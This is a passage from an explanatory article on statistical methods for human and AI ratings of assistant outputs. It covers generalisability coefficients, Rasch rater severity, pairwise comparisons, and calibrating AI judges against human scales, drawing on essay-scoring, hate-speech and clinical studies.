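| Student × task (st) | Students do better on different tasks | 0.093 |
| Student × rater (sr) | Raters rank the students differently | 0.059 |
| Task × rater (tr) | Raters are harsher on different tasks | 0.000 |
| Remainder (str) | Everything else, including random error | 0.068 |

The generalisability coefficient is the share of variance in students' average scores that reflects real differences between students. With nₜ tasks and nᵣ raters, it equals

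σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₛₜ/nₜ + σ²ₛᵣ/nᵣ + σ²ₛₜᵣ/(nₜnᵣ))

For two stories and two raters, the coefficient is 0.286 / (0.286 + 0.047 + 0.030 + 0.017) = 0.755. For all four texts together, it was 0.81. The formula has no terms for tasks or raters alone because the same raters score every student on the same tasks, so a hard task or a harsh rater affects all students equally.

The same figures let us project the effect of adding stories or raters. Four stories and two raters would give 0.82, and two stories and four raters 0.80. Song and colleagues found that a third rater added little, and that a single rater would need at least four tasks of each type to reach 0.8. These projections are rough because the estimate of how much raters vary comes from only two raters.

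Raters can agree closely on one email and still learn little about how the student would write another, so agreement between raters gives too favourable a picture of how well a score generalises. On a single email task, two raters' scores correlated at about 0.85. When Song and colleagues estimated how well one rater's score on one task would carry over to other raters and tasks, the coefficient was only 0.54.

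If the team wants to know whether an assistant meets a fixed limit, such as a mean harm rating below 1.5, the raters' severity matters too. The coefficient for absolute scores therefore adds the variances for tasks, raters and their combination to the denominator. For two stories and two raters, this lowers the coefficient from 0.755 to 0.61. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* reports a larger drop for one kind of creativity task, from 0.52 to 0.27. Even after averaging over three raters, differences in severity contributed more variance (0.117) than differences between the people tested (0.068).

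In the harmfulness study, assistants replace students and prompts replace tasks. Two assistants are too few to estimate how much assistants vary in general, so the standard error of the difference between them is more useful than a coefficient. Suppose a pilot gives variances of 0.40 for assistant × prompt, 0.02 for assistant × rater and 0.60 for the remainder, and the team can collect 300 ratings of each assistant.

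| Design | Variance of each assistant's mean | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 raters all score the same 100 prompts | 0.40/100 + 0.02/3 + 0.60/300 | 0.16 |
| 3 raters score 100 different prompts each | 0.40/300 + 0.02/3 + 0.60/300 | 0.14 |
| 30 raters score 10 different prompts each | 0.40/300 + 0.02/30 + 0.60/300 | 0.09 |

A rating study benefits from giving each rater different prompts and from using more raters. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) reached the same conclusion using 60 crowdworkers' ratings of summaries from five sources. For a fixed number of ratings, scoring each summary once ranked the systems at least as reliably as scoring it several times, and usually more reliably. Scoring each summary once was also more likely to detect differences.

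Three to five ratings per reply make sense when the team has to judge individual replies, for example to decide which ones broke a safety policy. To compare assistants, the team should spend most of its budget on new prompts and more raters, and collect repeated ratings only for the shared set.

### Ratings or pairwise comparisons

The team could also show raters both replies to a prompt and ask which is more harmful. A rater's constant severity ρ then has no effect, because (θ_A − ρ) − (θ_B − ρ) = θ_A − θ_B. The Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into a score for each system, where the difference between two systems' scores is the log-odds that a rater picks the first system's reply as the more harmful. But ratings have the same advantage if each rater scores both replies.

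Comparisons don't measure the absolute level of harm. Two assistants may each win half the time whether both give instructions for making poison or neither ever does any harm.

Comparisons can also mislead when one assistant fails rarely but badly, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out. Suppose that on 95 of 100 prompts A's reply is harmless and B's is slightly tactless, but on the other five A gives dangerous instructions and B refuses. A wins 95 comparisons and leads by ln(95/5) = 2.94 logits. Mean ratings may not correct this. If harmless replies and refusals are rated 1, tactless replies 2 and dangerous ones 5, A's mean is 1.20 and B's is 1.95, so A still looks safer. But the distribution of ratings, unlike the comparisons, shows that 5% of A's replies got the worst rating.

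The system-level method described earlier leaves each reader to weigh such failures. But a reader who sees ten replies has only about a 5% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 200 replies.

Steen and Markert compared ratings with rankings of five summaries. For coherence, annotators agreed more when ranking (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.43, against 0.22 for rating), and rankings gave reliable results in less time. For repetition, annotators agreed more when rating (0.27 against 0.18). Most summaries contained no repetition, so annotators had to rank summaries that were equally good. Harmfulness probably resembles repetition, because most replies from current assistants are harmless. Ratings are therefore the better choice for the team's main study. Comparisons would suit a dimension such as helpfulness, where nearly every pair of replies differs.

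### When plain means are enough

A team doesn't need a Rasch model if every rater scores both assistants' replies to the same prompts and the team only wants to know which assistant has the lower mean on one question, but it does need to avoid treating all the ratings as independent. Steen and Markert simulated systems of equal quality with 100 documents and three ratings per summary. When the same three annotators rated everything, ordinary tests gave a significant difference in about 40% of trials, instead of the intended 5%.

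A simple solution is to reduce each rater's ratings to one number. For each of the 20 raters, the team subtracts the mean rating of A from the mean rating of B across that rater's 20 prompts, then analyses the 20 differences. If they average 0.30 points with a standard deviation of 0.50, the standard error is 0.50/√20 = 0.11 and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.53. A mixed model with effects for raters and prompts serves the same purpose and can handle less regular designs.

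A Rasch analysis is worth the extra work when a balanced comparison is impossible or the team needs more than a difference in means. A company that tests a new version every few months will have different raters each time, and including some of the same replies in each round can keep the results on one scale. A Rasch model can also score individual replies, combine several questions into one measure and help the team find unusual raters. *Does Sparseness Matter?* (Wind, Jones and Grajeda, 2023) found that, in simulations with few ratings per person, Rasch analysis revealed centrality and bias more readily than generalisability theory did.

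When the links between raters are weak, Rasch adjustment can make scores worse. McEwen (2018), in *The Effects of Incomplete Rating Designs on Results from Many-Facets-Rasch Model Analyses*, compared results from incomplete essay-rating designs with those from a fully crossed design. Plain averages were often closer to the fully crossed results than Rasch-adjusted averages, especially when there were few links. A team that can't arrange a good set of shared replies should balance the assignment of replies to raters and use plain averages.

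### What to report

Steen and Markert examined 95 human evaluations of summaries published between 2017 and 2019, and only 26 fully described who had rated what. Many gave only the number of documents and the number of ratings per summary. A study with 100 summaries and three ratings of each could have used three raters or 300, and the results would deserve very different degrees of confidence. A report on the harmfulness study should include:

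- the definition of harm, the exact questions and answers, and any categories the team merged
- how the team chose the prompts, and any weights it used
- how many raters took part, how the team recruited and trained them, and whom it excluded and why
- how many replies each rater scored, how many ratings each reply received, and which replies all raters shared
- the share of ratings in each category for each assistant, as well as the means
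- the statistical model, with uncertainty that allows for both the choice of raters and the choice of prompts
- the individual ratings, with anonymous rater codes, so that others can repeat the analysis

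## Can AI judges be placed on a human rating scale?

AI judges are cheap enough to rate every output several times. For *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) sent 110,571 requests to AI judges, most of them to score essays, for about $460. A team that wants to use such scores in place of human ones needs to know whether a judge's 4 means the same as a person's 4. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) note that researchers typically check a judge by its correlation or agreement with human ratings. But correlation is unaffected by a judge's severity, and agreement statistics mix differences in severity with other kinds of disagreement.

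### Similar correlations, different severity

Sunkavalli had 12 models score 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and the rest came from ASAP, an English dataset from a 2012 essay-scoring competition. ENEM essays receive 0 to 1,000 points. The table shows six of the judges. Its last column is the error that would remain if we corrected each judge's scores for their average difference from the human scores, for example √(243² − 189²) = 153 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

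| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human score | Typical error | Error without the average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 | 180 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 | 163 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 | 161 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 | 158 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 216 | 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 | 153 |

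The 12 AI judges' average scores span 219 points, but each judge's scores correlate with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. ENEM essays are scored on five dimensions in steps of 40 points, so the harshest and most lenient judges differ by more than a full step per dimension.

The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, and nobody recorded who gave them. This makes the zero point uncertain, but it doesn't affect the 219-point span, because that is a difference between judges. In each of four sets of ASAP essays, the average scores of the two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the score range or less, while the AI judges' averages spanned 15% to 33%. Eleven judges will usually span a wider range than two people, but the standard deviation of the judges' severities was also 8 to 15 times the value implied by the human pair.

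Severity can also affect which judge looks best. Sonnet 4.6 has the largest typical error of the 12 judges, but the smallest once we remove the average difference. The same adjustment moves Llama 3.3 70B from the middle of the list to last place.

Sunkavalli had preregistered a different test, which ranked the judges by weighted kappa before and after a severity correction. Several pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest reversal was 0.029, and chance alone could produce reversals of up to 0.107 across so many pairs. This null result doesn't rule out small effects, and it applies to the ranking of judges, not essays.

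*Judging the Judges* (2026), a Rasch analysis of school writing, found that a language model matched a human expert's overall severity. But similar severity does not guarantee reliable scores. In the Chinese exam that Song and colleagues analysed, AI judges differed less in severity than human raters, but their scores were less reliable. With two raters and two texts of each type, the generalisability coefficient was 0.71 for AI judges and 0.81 for human raters.

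### Anchoring a judge

Anchoring places an AI judge's severity on the human scale. The analyst first fits the many-facet Rasch model to human ratings alone to estimate each output's quality and each dimension's difficulty. The judge then rates the same outputs, and the analyst refits the model with those estimates held fixed. The judge's ratings can therefore affect only the estimates of its own severity and the category thresholds.

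Suppose human ratings put some replies at θ = 1 for harmfulness, and the question "Is this reply harmful?" has a difficulty of 0. A person with a severity of 0 answers yes for 73% of these replies. If an AI judge answers yes for 88%, its log-odds are 2 instead of 1, so its severity is −1, which means it flags replies more readily than the person does.

The alternative is to fit human and AI ratings together, as Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, did. Two certified human raters and ten models scored 120 texts by 30 American students of Chinese. The analysis set the average severity of all 12 raters to zero, with these results for overall scores:

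| Rater | Severity in logits | Severity relative to the two people's average |
|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | −0.81 | −0.31 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | −0.37 | 0.14 |
| First human rater | −0.20 | 0.31 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.25 | 1.76 |

ChatGPT 4, which the paper describes as the most neutral rater, is neutral only relative to a panel made up mostly of AI judges. It is about half a logit harsher than the average of the two human raters, and the other nine models are also harsher than that average. Moving the zero point, as in the last column, corrects this, but the scale still mostly reflects the AI judges' ratings, because they gave ten of the 12 ratings behind each student's estimated ability.

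The composition of the panel may also explain why both human raters had an infit of about 0.6, which Jiao and colleagues interpret as possible centrality. The Rasch model assumes that all raters are equally consistent, so humans who are more consistent than most of the panel would also have a low infit. The journal version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), warns that the sample is too small to rank the language models.

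Anchoring treats the human values as exact, so many people should have rated each anchor output. The judge also has to rank the outputs roughly as people do. Otherwise its severity is an average over its disagreements with them, and correcting for severity can't remove those disagreements.

### Nine models on the hate speech scale

Sachdeva and Boudol anchored nine models to the Measuring Hate Speech scale using 70 comments, each rated by more than 200 people. All nine models were less severe than the median person, which on this scale means they flagged comments more readily. Their severities ranged from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. If a person with a severity of 0 would say yes to a question about a comment half the time, GPT-5.4 would say yes 54% of the time and Llama 78%. In a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag comments less readily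 (correlation 0.52).

A single severity estimate for each model doesn't show how its severity varies between questions. Sachdeva and Boudol added an interaction term for each combination of model and question, and 30 of the 90 terms were significant. Chance would produce only about nine, even at a lenient 10% significance level. All nine models were more likely to call a comment hate speech than their overall severity predicted, but most were less likely than predicted to say that it dehumanised a group or called for violence or genocide.

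For example, one comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language, and 65% of people but only two of the nine models rated it dehumanising. Another comment, about violence against disabled people, was rated violent by about 88% of both people and models, but 75% of people and only one model rated it genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol think the models interpret the most serious questions literally but apply the general label "hate speech" broadly, perhaps because of safety training. Subtracting a single severity value would therefore correct the answers to some questions too much and to others too little.

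Several AI judges can look very reliable because they agree with one another, even when they all depart from the human standard in the same way. On the hate speech question, the models agreed with one another better than people did (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.861 for models and 0.662 for people). But their agreement with the median human answer was the lowest of the ten questions, with an average weighted kappa of 0.70.

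Sachdeva and Boudol also tested whether severity depended on the group that a comment was about, using 5,990 comments and 14 groups. Of the 126 combinations of model and group, 82 showed a significant difference. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. With so many comments, even small differences can be significant, so the count of 82 doesn't measure their size. The differences may also come from the human ratings rather than the models. If the human annotators had underrated hatred of Muslims, a model that applied the same standard to all groups would still appear to flag comments about Muslims too readily.

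In a separate analysis, the researchers built a scale from the models' ratings alone. Its ranking of the comments had a rank correlation of 0.916 with the human ranking, so anchoring would add little for someone who only wants to rank comments. The scales differed more in their spacing than in their order. Dehumanisation, violence and genocide were further apart in difficulty on the AI scale, so a given distance in logits means something different on each scale.

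The human answers to those three questions also ended up in two categories, so the disordered thresholds aren't specific to AI judges. The five answer options may not suit these questions.

### Which cases are hard to judge?

Even if an AI judge has the right severity and ranks outputs well on average, the cases where its ratings are unreliable may differ from those where a person's are. Cong and colleagues studied this with the SummEval summaries and 17 small open models. They fitted separate Rasch models to the human and AI ratings, then compared the two scales without anchoring one to the other.

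The two sets of quality estimates had a correlation of 0.37. (The 0.69 mentioned earlier is the rank correlation between the human experts and the seven largest judges.)

Cong and colleagues then measured how hard each summary was to rate on each dimension, as the average distance between the actual ratings and the model's predictions. Suppose the model predicts ratings of 4, 3.5 and 3 from three raters, and they give 5, 2 and 3. The distances are 1, 1.5 and 0, so the difficulty is 0.83. Rater severity doesn't affect this figure directly, because the predictions already allow for it.

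Human and AI difficulty had a correlation of only 0.145. In the comparison between experts and larger judges, where the quality estimates agreed much better, the rank correlation for difficulty was still only 0.092. Some of the gap between quality and difficulty could be noise, because a few human ratings give only a rough estimate of how hard a case is. But noise alone would not explain why the two groups struggled with different dimensions:

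| Dimension | Hard for people | Hard for AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the article | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Here "hard" means above the median difficulty for that group of raters. To judge consistency, a rater has to check the summary's claims against the article, which Cong and colleagues suggest was a particular burden for the AI judges. These judges had at most 14 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to stronger models.

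A team could use human raters for the cases that are hard for AI but easy for people. Cong and colleagues tried to predict these cases from features such as length and the number of digits. Given one such case and one other, their model picked the right one about 63% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. That is not accurate enough to decide which ratings need a human check.

### Keeping a judge calibrated

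The simplest correction for severity is to have people and the judge score the same anchor outputs, then subtract the average difference between the judge's scores and the human scores from every score the judge gives. When Sunkavalli tested this on ENEM essays, the judges' typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Going beyond 10 anchors hardly helped because most of the remaining error was disagreement about particular essays.

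This remaining error matters for decisions about individual essays. With a pass mark of 600 points, 56% of all essays passed on the human scores but failed on Nova Lite's. Calibration on 100 essays reduced this to 10%, but another 16% now passed on Nova Lite's scores and failed on the human ones, so the two still disagreed on about a quarter of the essays.

Subtracting a constant is also not enough if the judge's severity depends on quality. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of ENEM essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Some of this is regression to the mean, because the essays with the highest human scores include some that people overrated. The ASAP essays had a second human rater, so Sunkavalli sorted the essays by one rater's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other's. The pattern remained in two of the four sets,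 disappeared in one and reversed in another. Anchor outputs should therefore cover the whole range of quality.

An AI judge's calibration applies only to the exact task it was calibrated on. When the judges gave ENEM essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, the severity of some judges changed by more than half a standard deviation of the human scores. Rewording the English rubric considerably changed the judges' ranking by severity, but rewording the Portuguese one had little effect.

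A new version of a judge also needs a new calibration. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. The other three version changes shifted scores by 19 to 71 points. Sunkavalli used the models through a hosting service, so changes in the service's software may have contributed to these shifts. A school that switched to Sonnet 4.6 between two exams could mistake the effect of the new judge for a decline in its students' writing. Rescoring 20 fixed essays would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift would require about 100 essays.

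Repeating the same request to a judge is less useful, because a single score was already consistent enough by the usual standard for nine of the 12 judges, and averaging several scores can't remove a bias they share.

To reduce halo, a team can ask the judge about each dimension in a separate request. In a test with six cheaper models, this lowered the typical correlation between dimensions that the Rasch model left unexplained from 0.31 to 0.16. It isn't clear that judges have more halo than people. Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that they might, but it used different essays and dimensions for the two groups. When both groups rated the same ASAP essays on the same dimensions, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters.

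Asking each question in a separate request can change a judge's severity too. When Sachdeva and Boudol did this with their hate speech questions, MiniMax M2.5's severity moved from −0.40 to −1.03 logits, although most of the other models moved by less than 0.2. A team that splits up its questions should do so before it calibrates the judge.

### From essays and hate speech to AI behaviour

As with human raters, an AI judge's constant severity doesn't affect the comparison when one version of the judge rates two assistants' replies to the same prompts. But it matters if a team compares an assistant's scores with a fixed limit on harm, or this month's scores with those from an older judge.

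The size and direction of the errors may differ considerably between tasks. The judges were mostly harsh on essays and quick to flag hate speech, but *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (Baek, Hur and Kim, 2026) cites medical evaluations in which AI judges gave higher scores than people did. No single correction, such as adding 100 points or subtracting half a logit, would work for all of these tasks.

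Baek and colleagues had four open models write treatment recommendations for 16 invented diabetes patients, and each model then scored all the recommendations from 0 to 100. Without a patient-specific rubric, Gemma 4 gave scores about 13 points higher than Qwen 3.5 did, a gap almost as large as the one between recommendations written with and without reference documents. When the models used a rubric for each patient, the gap disappeared or reversed on five of the seven questions about each recommendation. A correction for Gemma's leniency estimated from the scores given without these rubrics would have made the scores given with them worse.

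An AI judge may also favour its own writing, a problem that does not arise when it rates essays or social media comments written by people. Without the rubric, Gemma 4 scored its own recommendations 0.9 points higher than the other models', and with the rubric it scored them 4.4 points lower. This could be a change in self-preference, as Baek and colleagues treat it, or Gemma's recommendations may have been worse than the others and the rubric may have made its scores more accurate. The study had no human ratings that could be used to choose between these explanations.

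Anchoring to human ratings could separate a judge's self-preference from real differences in quality. If people have already rated the recommendations, the analyst can add an interaction term for each combination of judge and system. This term shows whether a judge scores its own outputs higher than the human ratings and the judge's general severity predict. Dubois and colleagues propose an equivalent term in an ordinal regression that includes human and AI raters. They demonstrate it on simulated data, so their results show how to detect self-preference but not how common it is.

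If an assistant gives harmful replies to 1% of prompts, a random sample of 100 anchor outputs will contain about one, which is far too few to estimate how severely the judge treats harm. The team should deliberately include more harmful replies. It should also add outputs from new systems as they appear, because anchors from older, weaker systems may contain nothing as good as the outputs the judge now has to rate.

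The choice of human raters matters as much as the choice of outputs. For factual accuracy, the team can anchor the judge to experts who check the sources. For harm, anchoring to the average of all raters would make the largest group's standard the zero point. The team could instead calibrate the judge against each group separately, which might show that it matches one group's standard but misses replies that another group considers harmful.
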